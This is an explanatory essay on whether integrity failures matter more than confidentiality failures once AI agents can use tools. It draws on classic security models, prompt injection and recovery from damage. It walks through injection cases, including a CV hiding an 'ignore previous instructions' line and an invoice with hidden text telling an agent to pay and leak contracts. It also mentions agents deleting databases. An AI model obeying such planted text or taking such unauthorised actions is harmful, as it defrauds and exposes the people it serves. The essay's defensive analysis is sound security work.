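# Integrity failures versus confidentiality failures in AI systems that can act

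## What confidentiality, integrity and availability mean for a chatbot and for an agent

Computer security protects three properties of information and the systems that hold it. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those authorised to have it. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes, destroys or forges data, instructions or actions. Availability means that authorised users can use a system when they need it. A stolen customer list is a loss of confidentiality, a falsified bank balance is a loss of integrity, and a website knocked offline is a loss of availability.

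*Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, an essay on security specialist Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, describes how availability mattered most on the web in the 1990s and how confidentiality became the priority as personal data accumulated. It predicts that integrity "will be paramount" in a world of AI agents. A stronger claim is that integrity failures become more serious than confidentiality failures once an AI model can use tools and change things in the world. One objection is that owners can often restore altered data from a copy but can't take back a leaked secret. The dispute depends partly on what confidentiality, integrity and availability cover, and they cover more for an agent, which acts, than for a chatbot, which only answers.

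### The definitions, and the problem of deletion

US federal agencies take their definitions of confidentiality, integrity and availability from *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2004. The wording of the definitions comes from a federal statute.

- Confidentiality is "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure", which includes protecting privacy and trade secrets. Its loss is the unauthorised disclosure of information.
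- Integrity is "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". It also takes in authenticity and non-repudiation, meaning that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message. Its loss is the unauthorised modification or destruction of information.
- Availability is "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". Its loss is the disruption of access or use.

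The second definition includes "destruction", but a deleted file is also unavailable, so some classification schemes put deletion under availability. Verizon's yearly analysis of security incidents, the *2026 DBIR* (2026), lists destruction and deletion among losses of availability, and keeps integrity for unauthorised insertion, modification and manipulation. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, makes the same distinction in its guide for organisations, *Personal data breaches* (2025), where altering personal data is an integrity breach and destroying it is an availability breach. By contrast, *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools for AI agents, puts the deletion of an agent's data under integrity, and several of the older definitions of integrity in NIST's glossary also mention destroying or removing data.

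From here on, deleting data counts as an integrity failure that often causes a loss of availability. This follows FIPS 199 and distinguishes what happened to the data from what users notice. An attacker who floods a server with requests makes it unavailable without changing its stored data, while an attacker who deletes a record that no one opens for a year damages the data long before anyone notices. Ransomware both alters data and makes it unavailable. In one of the EDPB's examples, an attacker encrypts much of a hospital's data without copying any out, and the hospital has to cancel or postpone operations while it restores a backup. The encryption is an unauthorised modification, and the disruption to operations results from the loss of availability.

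Using FIPS 199 instead of Verizon's scheme classifies many more incidents, especially wiped databases, as integrity failures, which favors the claim that integrity failures are the worse kind. Readers who prefer Verizon's scheme would need to reclassify those cases when weighing the evidence. Any count based on that scheme will show fewer integrity failures than one based on FIPS 199.

### How an agent works

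A chatbot takes in text and gives back text. An agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it act through tools, often over many steps. The programmer Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the AI company's documentation for programmers, sets out the loop:

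1. An application sends the model its context, which is all the text the model has to work from: the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools, and the user's request.
2. The model returns either a finished answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details, such as the recipient and body of an email.
3. Ordinary software executes the call.
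4. The software adds the result to the context and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model stops asking for tools.

Anthropic writes that "the model never runs anything on its own." A model can describe sending an email, but it needs a tool to send one. Some tools only read information, such as by searching the web or opening a file. Others take state-changing actions, which leave a lasting change outside the agent. The damage an agent can do therefore depends as much on the tools its developer has connected, and the rights those tools have, as on the model.

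An agent's model and the software around it communicate through simple text. In an example from Willison's *How coding agents work*, the developer instructs the model to end its turn with a certain phrase if it needs a weather report. The user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the model produces the phrase with the city's name in it. The software detects the phrase, looks up the weather, and adds the answer (61 degrees, partly cloudy) to the end of the conversation. Because the model retains nothing between calls, the software resends the whole conversation each time, and the model receives it as one long sequence of tokens, the numbers that stand for pieces of text.

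So the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever a tool has fetched all arrive in the same stream. In both Willison's example and Anthropic's protocol, the tool's output comes back inside a message from the user's side of the conversation. Labels mark which part is which, but they don't enforce the separation. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) by comparing language models with databases. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so a programmer can pass it a value that it will never run as a command, whatever the value contains. A language model has no such division, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens before it.

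In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in material the model will read, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The candidate needs no direct access to the recruiter's system. Developers can train models to give less weight to instructions inside data, or mark the data more clearly. Both make an attack less likely to succeed, but neither creates a firm boundary between data and instructions. David C would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The term adapts "confused deputy" from older security theory, where it means a trusted program that someone with fewer rights induces to misuse its own rights.

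Some attacks of this kind contain no instruction. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) dispute the usual view that these attacks are commands hidden in data. They describe an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email doesn't tell the model to do anything improper, but the claim of approval may be false. A defence that makes the agent disregard all such claims would also make it disregard genuine approvals.

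### One email, two systems

Suppose a clerk in a small firm's accounts department receives an email with an invoice that appears to come from a supplier. The email says the supplier has changed banks and the finance director has approved the new account. It also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to pay at once and forward the firm's contracts to an outside address.

The clerk might give this email to a chatbot that can only summarise, and whose reply appears as plain text on the clerk's screen. Or an agent with tools to read files, send mail and pay invoices might process it.

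| | Chatbot that can only summarise | Agent that can read files, send mail and pay invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The summary repeats the developer's hidden instructions or an earlier part of the conversation. Only the clerk sees it. | The agent emails the contracts to the attacker, or copies a password from a file into a reply to a colleague. |
| Integrity | The summary presents the new bank account as confirmed, or leaves out the odd details that would have made the clerk suspicious. | The agent pays the false invoice, or writes to other staff in the clerk's name. |
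| Availability | The summary comes back empty or never finishes. The clerk opens the email and reads it. | The agent repeats costly tool calls until its budget runs out, or the false payment leaves too little money for real bills. |

The chatbot's misleading summary is already an integrity failure. In a slide presentation, NIST researcher Vassilev defines an integrity violation as an attack that causes incorrect model output, whether or not anything further happens. But before the summary can affect a payment, the clerk has to believe it, open the banking system and enter the new account number, and could ring the supplier at any point along the way. This protection depends on the clerk's attention, which a fluent summary may well lower. The agent has no such protection unless the developer makes payments wait for the clerk's approval. The difference between the two systems is therefore a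 matter of degree, since an agent that must ask before every payment behaves much like a chatbot as far as payments go.

The email is the same in both cases, and the model might be too. Natanzi and Tang (2026) write in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. With the clerk's agent, an attacker could read all the files and pay out all the money that the agent can, but could not delete records, because none of the three tools can delete anything.

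Confidentiality is also at greater risk, because the agent can read the firm's contracts and send email to the attacker, whereas the chatbot had nobody to leak information to. Tools make failures of all three properties more serious, but this example alone doesn't show which property they affect most.

### Three senses of integrity

The agent's payment of the false invoice is an integrity failure, even though the firm's ledger correctly records the amount, the date and the receiving account, and no one has tampered with the model. Identifying what lost its integrity requires distinguishing three meanings of the word.

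Integrity traditionally means the integrity of data. A NIST practice guide describes this as the property that nobody has altered data without authority in storage, during processing or in transit. The chatbot's false summary is an integrity failure in this sense, since the clerk asked for the contents of an email and received something else. Schneier on Security extends the term to accuracy and completeness from the moment of collection, and even calls the "undo" button a primitive integrity measure. Under this broader definition, almost any mistake by an AI model is an integrity failure, which makes the word less useful for comparing kinds of failure.

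Integrity of actions means that the agent does what an authorised person asked. This is what failed when the agent paid the invoice. The most developed account comes from Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, who compare an agent to a compiler, the program that turns a programmer's source code into instructions for a machine. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of the source code. A correct agent, they argue, preserves the intent of its user, from the request in plain language down to the operation that finally runs. They break this into four conditions:

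- Instruction integrity: every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user.
- Data flow integrity: sensitive data does not travel through tool calls to unauthorised destinations.
- Judgment integrity: irrelevant material in what the agent reads does not sway its decisions.
- Tool integrity: each tool does only what its description declares.

The condition on judgment can be stated formally. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted material the agent must read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) its decision. Let *δ* be an addition to *d* that does not change the right answer, such as a boast in a scientific paper that experts admire it. Judgment integrity requires that *J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*) for every such *δ*, where *d* ⊕ *δ* is *d* with *δ* inserted. An agent reviewing the paper should give it the same score with or without the boast.

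Qu and colleagues argue that the four conditions are enough together, because an agent is always reasoning, constructing an action or executing one, and each way of corrupting those steps breaks one of the conditions. Their scheme needs two adjustments before it can be used to compare integrity with confidentiality. First, it covers only departures from the user's intent caused by an attack, and should also cover mistakes, such as an agent misreading an honest request and paying the wrong supplier. NIST's glossary definition of *system integrity* covers manipulation "whether intentional or accidental". Second, leaks should also count as confidentiality failures. Three of the four violations that Qu and colleagues give as examples expose private data: a stolen login key, a set of forwarded files, and secret settings copied into a report. If every leak by an agent counts only as an integrity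 failure, the definition alone decides the comparison in favour of integrity. A forwarded contract is better described as both an unauthorised action and an unauthorised disclosure, with the harm of the disclosure counted under confidentiality.

Integrity of the model means that nobody has tampered with it. Natanzi and Tang list altered model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), poisoned training data, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when a particular input appears. A backdoored model may work faultlessly for months, so a model can lack integrity while all its actions and data are still sound. The reverse is more common with prompt injection, where an untampered model carries out a wrong action. A failure in one sense of integrity can also lead to a failure in another. One of the attacks in *MalTool* inserts false records into an agent's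 memory, which corrupts data first and then any actions that rely on those records.

### Where the US government drew the line in 2026

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, asked developers and security researchers for advice on securing agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that gives it tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The notice covers only systems whose actions can cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". It excludes chatbots and systems that retrieve documents to answer questions, unless they act autonomously or bear directly on agent security.

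Within that limit, the inquiry covers attacks through hostile text or poisoned training data, models with deliberate backdoors, and models that no one has compromised but whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example because they pursue the wrong objective. It also covers how far developers have got with undoing an agent's unwanted actions.

The inquiry covers AI systems that can change things, not just read them. An office assistant that can only look up documents would ordinarily fall outside it, even if it committed a serious breach of confidentiality by showing one employee another's salary. An agent that emails the same figure to the whole staff falls inside it, because a sent email is a lasting change in the world. The notice does not rank confidentiality, integrity and availability; its scope reflects a judgment about which systems needed new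 advice.

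## The theoretical argument: which failure leads to the other

The best-known case for putting integrity first comes from Schneier, whose history of the web moves from availability to confidentiality to integrity. *The Age of Integrity* (Schneier on Security, June 2025) adds, "Most of the attacks against AI systems are integrity attacks." Examples include prompt injection and small stickers on road signs that fool a self-driving car. In both cases, the model can't tell legitimate input from malicious input.

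In March 2026, at the RSAC security conference in San Francisco, Schneier emphasized more what AI systems do. According to SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026), Schneier said, "When computers have write access to the world, correctness is paramount." Without integrity, a car gets the wrong braking distance and a power grid gets the wrong response. Schneier also said that, without integrity, no company should give AI access to its sensitive data.

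The history is weak evidence for a ranking. It shows which problem engineers worked on in each period, not necessarily the one that did the most harm. The claim about attacks on AI isn't backed by a count, and it concerns how attackers get in. An attacker who gets in by prompt injection may then steal data. Schneier's remark about sensitive data is more useful because it is about how one property depends on the other. He says that if an AI system lacks integrity, its secrets aren't safe either. If the reverse isn't true, that is a reason to put integrity first, and it doesn't rely on the history of the web.

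### Levels of secrecy and levels of trust

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) describes such a computer mathematically. Its model consists of subjects, which are running programs acting for users, and objects, such as files. It defines a security compromise as unauthorised access to information.

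The developed model has two main rules. Write *sl*(*x*) for the security level of a subject or object *x*.

- No reading up: subject *s* may read object *o* only if *sl*(*o*) ≤ *sl*(*s*).
- No writing down: *s* may write to *o* only if *sl*(*s*) ≤ *sl*(*o*).

The ban on writing down guards against faulty or malicious programs. Without it, a program cleared for secret files could copy one into a public file, where anyone could read it without reading up. In a later volume of the same series, Bell (1974) exempts a program from this ban only if someone has shown that it will not leak information this way.

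These rules let information move only towards greater secrecy, but they don't stop a program with no clearance from adding false entries to a top-secret file, because doing so discloses nothing. Kenneth Biba addressed this problem in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). His example is a database of interstate transport routes that many ordinary programs consult and that military logistics programs depend on in a national emergency. Everybody should be able to read the database but almost nobody should be able to change it, and no single level of secrecy can meet both requirements.

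Biba therefore gave each subject and object a separate integrity level, *il*(*x*). For an object, the level reflects how much damage sabotage of it could do. Both rules then run the other way:

- No reading down: *s* may read *o* only if *il*(*s*) ≤ *il*(*o*).
- No writing up: *s* may write to *o* only if *il*(*o*) ≤ *il*(*s*).

Suppose a program *s* reads object *o*₁ and writes to object *o*₂. The rules require *il*(*o*₂) ≤ *il*(*s*) ≤ *il*(*o*₁), so the program can't carry data from a less trusted place to a more trusted one. The same inequality holds each time another program passes the data along. Biba wrote that malicious modification could matter more than disclosure "in some circumstances", which is a much weaker claim than Schneier's.

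### An agent, a web page and a ledger

An agent might work with two integrity levels, low for the open web and high for a company's ledger. It has to look up an exchange rate on a web page and then enter a converted payment in the ledger.

Under Biba's strict policy, the agent has one fixed level. If that level is high, the agent can't read the page, because that would require high ≤ low. If it is low, the agent can read the page but can't write to the ledger, because that would also require high ≤ low. No level allows both steps, so any agent that does this job breaks one of the rules.

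Biba also described looser policies. Under the low-water-mark policy, a program may read anything, but reading something less trusted than itself lowers its level to match. After program *s* reads object *o*, its level is *il*′(*s*) = min(*il*(*s*), *il*(*o*)). Under the ring policy, levels stay fixed and programs may read anything, but they still may not write up.

| Policy | Agent reads the web page | Agent then writes to the ledger |
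|---|---|---|
| Strict, agent rated high | Refused | Allowed, but without the exchange rate |
| Strict, agent rated low | Allowed | Refused |
| Low-water mark, agent starts high | Allowed, and the agent drops to low | Refused |
| Ring, agent rated high | Allowed | Allowed |

Biba found the low-water-mark policy "rather disagreeable" in practice because a program can lock itself out of files it needs and can recover only by starting over. The ring policy works, but the program must check that what it reads is sound. A language model is badly suited to this because it has no firm boundary between data and instructions.

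*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies the low-water-mark idea to agents. Once the model has read untrusted data, it may no longer authorise an action that needs high integrity, unless a trusted channel endorses the step. Some defences enforce this by tracking trust labels automatically. The rule identifies a route by which an outsider could affect the ledger, but breaking it is not itself a harm. An agent that updates the ledger after reading a page with the correct exchange rate breaks the rule just as much as one that does so after reading a page with hidden instructions.

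If the page is also classified as public and the ledger as secret, Bell and LaPadula's rules allow an agent cleared for secrets to read the page and write to the ledger, but not to read the ledger and post its contents on the web. Biba's rules allow that posting, because it moves trustworthy data to an untrusted place, but forbid copying from the web to the ledger. The two models are mathematically mirror images, so they give no reason to rank integrity above confidentiality, or the other way round.

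In their 1987 paper *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, David Clark and David Wilson argued that companies usually care more about preventing fraud and error in their records than about preventing disclosure, and that military-style security levels don't prevent fraud and error. Their model relies on two older bookkeeping practices. First, staff may change important data only through approved transactions that keep the records consistent, as double-entry bookkeeping does by matching every debit with a credit. Second, no one person may carry out every step of a sensitive process, so the employee who orders goods can't also approve payment.

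The Clark–Wilson model suits the ledger better than Biba's strict policy because it accepts outside data, provided that an approved procedure checks the data and either turns it into a valid entry or rejects it. An agent could propose the payment while separate software compared the exchange rate with a second source. But a transaction can balance even when the invoice is false, which is why it matters to separate the duties of ordering, recording and paying. Giving all three to one agent removes that separation, and dividing them between two copies of the same model may not restore it, since text that fools one copy could well fool the other.

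### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told the story that gave this problem its name. Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, kept a compiler in a system directory. The compiler had permission to write files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also choose a file to receive debugging output. One user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it wrote debugging output over the billing records.

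The compiler drew authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. This was not a bug in the ordinary sense. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, unforgeable references that identify a file and carry the right to use it. The user would then have to supply a capability for the output file, and would not have one for the billing records.

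*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) formally defines a confused deputy. Let *U* be a user, *D* the deputy, and (*o*, *r*) the privilege of doing *r* to object *o*. A confused deputy is a case where *U* lacks (*o*, *r*), *D* has it, and *D* exercises it because of a request from *U*. With prompt injection, the attacker often isn't a user of the system and makes the request through a web page or an email. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of security in multi-agent systems, describes the agent as authorized but the use as unintended.

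The definition doesn't depend on whether *r* is reading or writing, so a confused deputy can cause either an integrity failure or a confidentiality failure. Hardy's compiler destroyed data. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to show all staff salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does because its administrative work requires it. If the agent answers, the only harm is disclosure, since nothing in the database changes.

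### The dependence argument

An attacker who controls the clerk's accounts agent can make it mail out the contracts, pay false invoices, or waste its budget until it stops working. Reading one of the contracts may also be very damaging, but it doesn't let an attacker pay an invoice. On this argument, integrity comes first because losing control of an agent also puts confidentiality and availability at risk, whereas leaking a secret usually doesn't give anyone control of the agent.

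A similar dependence exists in ordinary computers. Bell and LaPadula's rules protect nothing unless software enforces them. Biba calls this software a reference monitor. It has to check every access, enforce the policy correctly, and be safe from unauthorised changes. Someone who can rewrite the monitor, or the list of clearances it uses, can read whatever they like, so secrecy depends on the integrity of the software and data that enforce it.

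The argument applies only to integrity failures that give an attacker control. An agent that misreads an honest request and pays the wrong supplier has failed in integrity, but nobody has gained power over it. A wrong entry in a ledger doesn't give anyone control either, unless the agent obeys the altered data, as it does its stored instructions or permissions. Control can also be partial. For example, flattering text in a scientific paper may raise the score a reviewing agent gives it without letting the paper's author send mail from the agent's account.

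Stolen credentials are the clearest exception in the other direction, where a confidentiality failure leads to an integrity failure. Many services accept bearer tokens, strings of characters that work for whoever holds them. As *Proof-of-Continuity* puts it, "Possession implies usability". If a token allows its holder to delete records, a thief can delete them even if the agent that leaked the token had no tool for doing so. The thief no longer needs the agent, so repairing it won't help until someone cancels the token. *Delegation Without Trust* accordingly lists token theft as a separate threat from the confused deputy.

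Other secrets help an attacker less directly. Someone who has read a firm's correspondence knows which invoices are due, who approves them and how the finance director writes, and can forge a much more convincing email. A copy of an agent's hidden instructions may show which checks it applies. These leaks make a later attack more likely to work. Only evidence about real attacks can show how often they matter.

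The argument also fails for an agent that can only read. Suppose a personnel assistant can search medical and salary records and answer questions about them, but has no tool for changing anything. An attacker who steers it can make it give false answers or slow it down, but the main danger is disclosure. The attacker may not even need to steer it, since the employee Siu and colleagues describe simply asked. For such a system, checking who may see which record protects more than any safeguard on state-changing actions would.

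So either failure can lead to the other, but integrity failures lead to confidentiality failures more readily. An attacker who controls an agent can do whatever its tools and permissions allow, which for a well-equipped agent usually includes leaking secrets. A leaked secret gives an attacker control only in particular cases. This asymmetry is greater when the agent has more tools or can read fewer credentials.

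### Intent-to-execution integrity

Qu and colleagues propose that an agent should preserve its user's intent through to execution, which goes further than the dependence argument. If their four conditions hold together, the agent should neither take wrong actions nor leak sensitive data to unauthorised destinations. Confidentiality would then follow from integrity. Whether the proposal supports the ranking depends on what the conditions contain.

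Instruction integrity addresses the confused deputy problem that arises when an agent takes orders from a web page instead of its user. Tool integrity addresses a danger Biba also described, in which one program supplies another with a malicious subroutine. Qu and colleagues are concerned with add-ons that outside contributors write for agents, such as an image generator with hidden code that steals a login key. Inspecting and confining the code both help, but neither proves that a tool does only what it is described as doing.

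Biba's strict policy would keep a trusted agent from reading untrusted material, but an agent that reviews papers has to read them, so judgment integrity applies to the agent's decision rather than to what it reads. Qu and colleagues regard this as the hardest of the four conditions to enforce, because the untrusted text is also the evidence for the decision and can't be kept out of the model's reasoning.

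Data flow integrity is largely a confidentiality property. It requires the system to mark sensitive data when the agent reads it, and to block any tool call that would send the marked data to an unauthorised destination. This is close to Bell and LaPadula's ban on "writing down" to a lower security level. Most of the examples are leaks, such as one user's private budget appearing in an answer to another user because the agent stored it in memory. But one is an integrity failure in the ordinary sense, in which the agent writes to a file path that it should only read from.

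Qu and colleagues say that such violations can occur "even when every tool call aligns to the user's intent". Without data flow integrity, the other three conditions don't guarantee secrecy, because an agent could follow only its user's instructions, judge soundly, use trustworthy tools, and still put a password in a report. The four conditions protect confidentiality because one of them, data flow integrity, already requires it. They are a sensible target for designers, and Qu and colleagues defend them as an ideal that current systems can't yet meet, but the fact that they protect confidentiality isn't independent evidence that integrity matters more.

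### The objection from definition

Schneier's argument has the same difficulty on a larger scale. *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, published on Schneier on Security, divides integrity into input, processing, storage and contextual integrity. Contextual integrity means that information flows in line with people's expectations. The example of a failure is a smart speaker that uses family conversations to build advertising profiles, which most people would call a breach of privacy. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the idea of contextual integrity as an account of privacy.

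The essay's list of integrity failures also includes, under storage integrity, a 2023 ChatGPT bug that showed users other people's conversation histories. Another entry is the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. By the usual definitions, the first was a loss of confidentiality and the second a loss of availability. If integrity means that a system works as it should, then every security failure is an integrity failure, and integrity is the most important property by definition, so no evidence could count against that claim.

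One defence of the broad usage is that the CrowdStrike update was defective software and the ChatGPT bug mixed up records that should have stayed apart, so in both cases something was incorrect before anyone lost service or privacy. But this defence is about causes, and it makes "integrity" cover both the cause of a leak and the leak itself. Clive Robinson, a reader who commented on *The Age of Integrity*, objected that integrity concerns only whether data arrives unchanged. On that view, a statement that was false from the start keeps its integrity if it reaches a model unchanged. Robinson added that owners can repair lost integrity but can do little about data that has escaped.

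On the narrowest definition, integrity covers only unauthorised changes to stored or transmitted data. A hijacked agent that forwards contracts has then suffered no integrity failure, because the files are unchanged. The dependence argument mostly fails under this definition, since changing a figure in a database rarely gives anyone control of an agent.

The wider definition used so far also covers unauthorised actions, while counting the harm of any leak under confidentiality. The dependence argument survives on this definition, with its exceptions, because control of the agent still comes first and still opens the way to both kinds of harm. But what it ranks is causes, and the first thing to fail often differs from the thing that suffers:

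| Event | What fails first | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes an agent forward contracts | Integrity of actions | Loss of confidentiality |
| Hidden text makes an agent pay a false invoice | Integrity of actions | An unauthorised payment |
| A thief uses a leaked token to alter a ledger | Confidentiality | Loss of data integrity |
| A faulty software update crashes computers | Integrity of software | Loss of availability |

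Suppose one hijacking of an AI agent costs a firm $50,000 in false payments and $200,000 through leaked contracts. The integrity failure caused the entire $250,000 loss, but four-fifths of the harm came from the breach of confidentiality. An engineer deciding what to fix should focus on the cause, because preventing the hijacking would have saved all the money. A firm deciding whether to give the agent access to its contracts or its bank account should focus on the harm, which depends on what the contracts are worth to a rival and whether the bank can recover the payments.

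## Which breaches can be undone

A false payment costs a firm less if the bank can recover it. The strongest objection to ranking integrity first rests on the same reasoning. In the discussion under *The Age of Integrity* on Schneier on Security, Clive Robinson argued that owners can repair lost integrity but can do little about leaked data. He compared integrity to a tap, which a plumber can mend, and data to the water that flows through it, which is gone once spilt.

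The objection rests on a real difference. Digital data is easy to copy, which helps an owner restore it but makes a leak hard to contain. Nobody can be sure of finding every copy of a leaked file, and people who have read it can't unlearn it.

But the objection covers only the data, not what people do with it. One of the essay's own examples of an integrity attack is murder by removing a note about an allergy from a medical record. A hospital can restore the note in minutes, but it can't undo the patient's death.

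### A simple loss model

The total loss *L* from a failure has three parts:

*L* = *h* × *t* + *R* + *P*

- *h* is the average harm per hour while the failure continues, such as lost sales or false payments.
- *t* is the number of hours until someone notices the failure and stops it.
- *R* is the cost of repair, such as staff time spent restoring and checking data.
- *P* is the harm that nobody can repair.

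Robinson's objection is about *R* and *P*. If an owner has a good backup, *R* is modest and *P* is close to zero. After a leak, no amount spent on *R* reduces *P* much. The objection leaves out *h* × *t*, which agents can make much larger.

Speed raises *h*. An agent that misunderstands a rule could spoil thousands of records in the time a clerk with the same misunderstanding might spoil ten. NIST received more than 80 substantive replies to its 2026 request for advice on securing agents. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, found that many replies treat agents as a new category, partly because agents take many steps by themselves "at machine speed".

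Silent corruption, meaning wrong changes that nobody notices when they happen, raises *t*. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) describes a test of 19 language models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, from programming to music notation. Even the leading models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content by the end of a long job. Developers have released stronger models since, so the figure may now be lower. The errors were few but severe and built up over time. A reader who checks only a few passages could easily miss errors like these.

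Silent errors also do more harm the longer they accumulate. Suppose an agent spoils *r* records a day and each wrong record does harm *c* per day until someone corrects it. After *T* days the harm is

∫₀ᵀ *c* *r* *s* d*s* = *c* *r* *T*² / 2

If the errors take twice as long to notice, they do four times as much harm. But people usually notice a missing database at once.

Leaks can be fast and silent too. An agent can forward a thousand contracts as quickly as it can alter them, and the originals stay in place, so nothing looks wrong. Speed and silence therefore don't by themselves make integrity failures worse than leaks, but they do mean that a backup isn't enough to make an integrity failure easy to undo.

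### Four invented cases

The four cases below are invented, along with all their figures.

At noon an agent deletes a shop's order database, as agents have done to real companies. The latest backup is six hours old. Staff notice at once because the website stops working, and they restore the backup by 4 p.m. The shop loses $2,000 an hour in sales for four hours, or $8,000. It spends $1,500 re-entering the morning's orders from confirmation emails and loses $500 on orders it can't reconstruct. The total loss is $10,000, mostly from the outage rather than the missing data.

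An agent that tidies patient records at a clinic mistakenly changes the dosage in another 50 records each day. A nurse discovers this after 45 days, when 2,250 records are wrong. The clinic's backups go back only 30 days, so even the oldest, from day 15, contains 750 wrong records. Restoring it would remove the other 1,500 errors but would also erase 30 days of genuine entries.

If the clinic has 40,000 records and no log of what the agent changed, staff have to check them all. At ten minutes each, that takes about 6,700 hours. With a reliable log, they would check only the 2,250 altered records, which would take 375 hours. Neither method can undo the doses patients have already taken. By the formula above, with *c* set to 1, the errors add up to about 50,600 days of wrong records before anyone notices.

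In the third case, an agent leaks a company's access key by posting it on a public web page, and the company replaces the key within two hours. Its logs show that nobody used the old key, which no longer works. The company has lost a little staff time. If a thief had used the key to copy the customer list, though, replacing the key would not have made the list secret again.

If an agent emails 10,000 of a clinic's medical records to a stranger who posts them online, the clinic has nothing to restore, because it still has every record. It can warn patients and ask websites to remove copies, but patients can't replace their diagnoses the way a company replaces a leaked key. Stopping the agent can prevent further leaks, but blackmailers and employers can still find the records already online.

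| Invented case | What failed | Harm before someone stops it | Repair | What nobody can repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted database, six-hour-old backup | Integrity, then availability | Four hours of lost sales | Restore the backup and re-enter orders | A few lost orders |
| 2,250 altered records, no clean copy | Integrity | Up to 45 days of wrong dosages | Check records by hand | Effects on patients, and any errors that staff miss |
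| Leaked key, replaced within two hours | Confidentiality | None, as nobody used the key | Issue a new key | Nothing |
| 10,000 leaked medical records | Confidentiality | Strangers read and copy the records | Warn patients and remove some copies | The patients' loss of privacy |

Either kind of failure can therefore be easy or hard to undo. An integrity failure is easy to repair if someone notices it while a clean copy still exists, which in the clinic would have meant within 30 days. A confidentiality failure is easy to repair if the owner can make the secret worthless before anyone uses it. Robinson's objection holds for the deleted database and the leaked medical records, but the opposite is true for the altered records and the leaked key.

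In its *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023), the US cybersecurity agency CISA classifies an incident's recoverability separately from its effects on operations and on information.

### How owners repair data

Owners have several ways to return data to an earlier state, each with its own limits.

- A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Restoring it loses all work done since then.
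- Point-in-time recovery combines a snapshot with a log of every later change. The database replays the log up to the moment before the error. This would have saved the shop's morning orders, but it works only if someone knows when the error began and the log goes back that far.
- A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The database can cancel the whole group until it commits, meaning that it makes the changes final.
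- A compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund or a cancellation.
- An append-only log accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. It shows what changed and, if it also holds the old values, lets software put them back.

None of these helps much if the agent can also delete the backups and logs, so owners need to keep them out of its reach. Each copy also creates a confidentiality risk, because a thief could steal it. In the same discussion on Schneier on Security, Robinson pointed out that blockchains, a kind of append-only log, conflict with the European right to have personal records erased.

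*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, whoever makes the repair must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. A log of past values may meet only the first condition.

Even inside one system, undoing an agent's mistake can destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi edited test files as an agent would, made a later change on behalf of a colleague, then tried to undo only the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work every time. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both edits affected the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

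Databases had similar problems. In one test, the agent's tool created a table and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, but also destroyed the new row. Another tool committed each change before reporting back to the agent, so a later command to cancel the transaction had no effect. These were small tests on artificial data, chosen to probe particular weaknesses, so they show how recovery can fail but not how often it does.

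### Actions that leave the owner's system

Backups work because the owner controls the data. Payments, messages, contracts and physical actions have effects in places the owner doesn't control.

- Money from a mistaken payment sits in someone else's account, and getting it back depends on the bank, the recipient or a court.
- A sent message is in the recipient's mailbox and perhaps in the recipient's memory.
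- A signed contract gives the other party rights that the signer usually can't cancel alone. In its reply to NIST, the electronic signature company Docusign raised the scenario of an agent renewing a $1 million contract without a checkpoint, as Wallsten and Oh Lam report.
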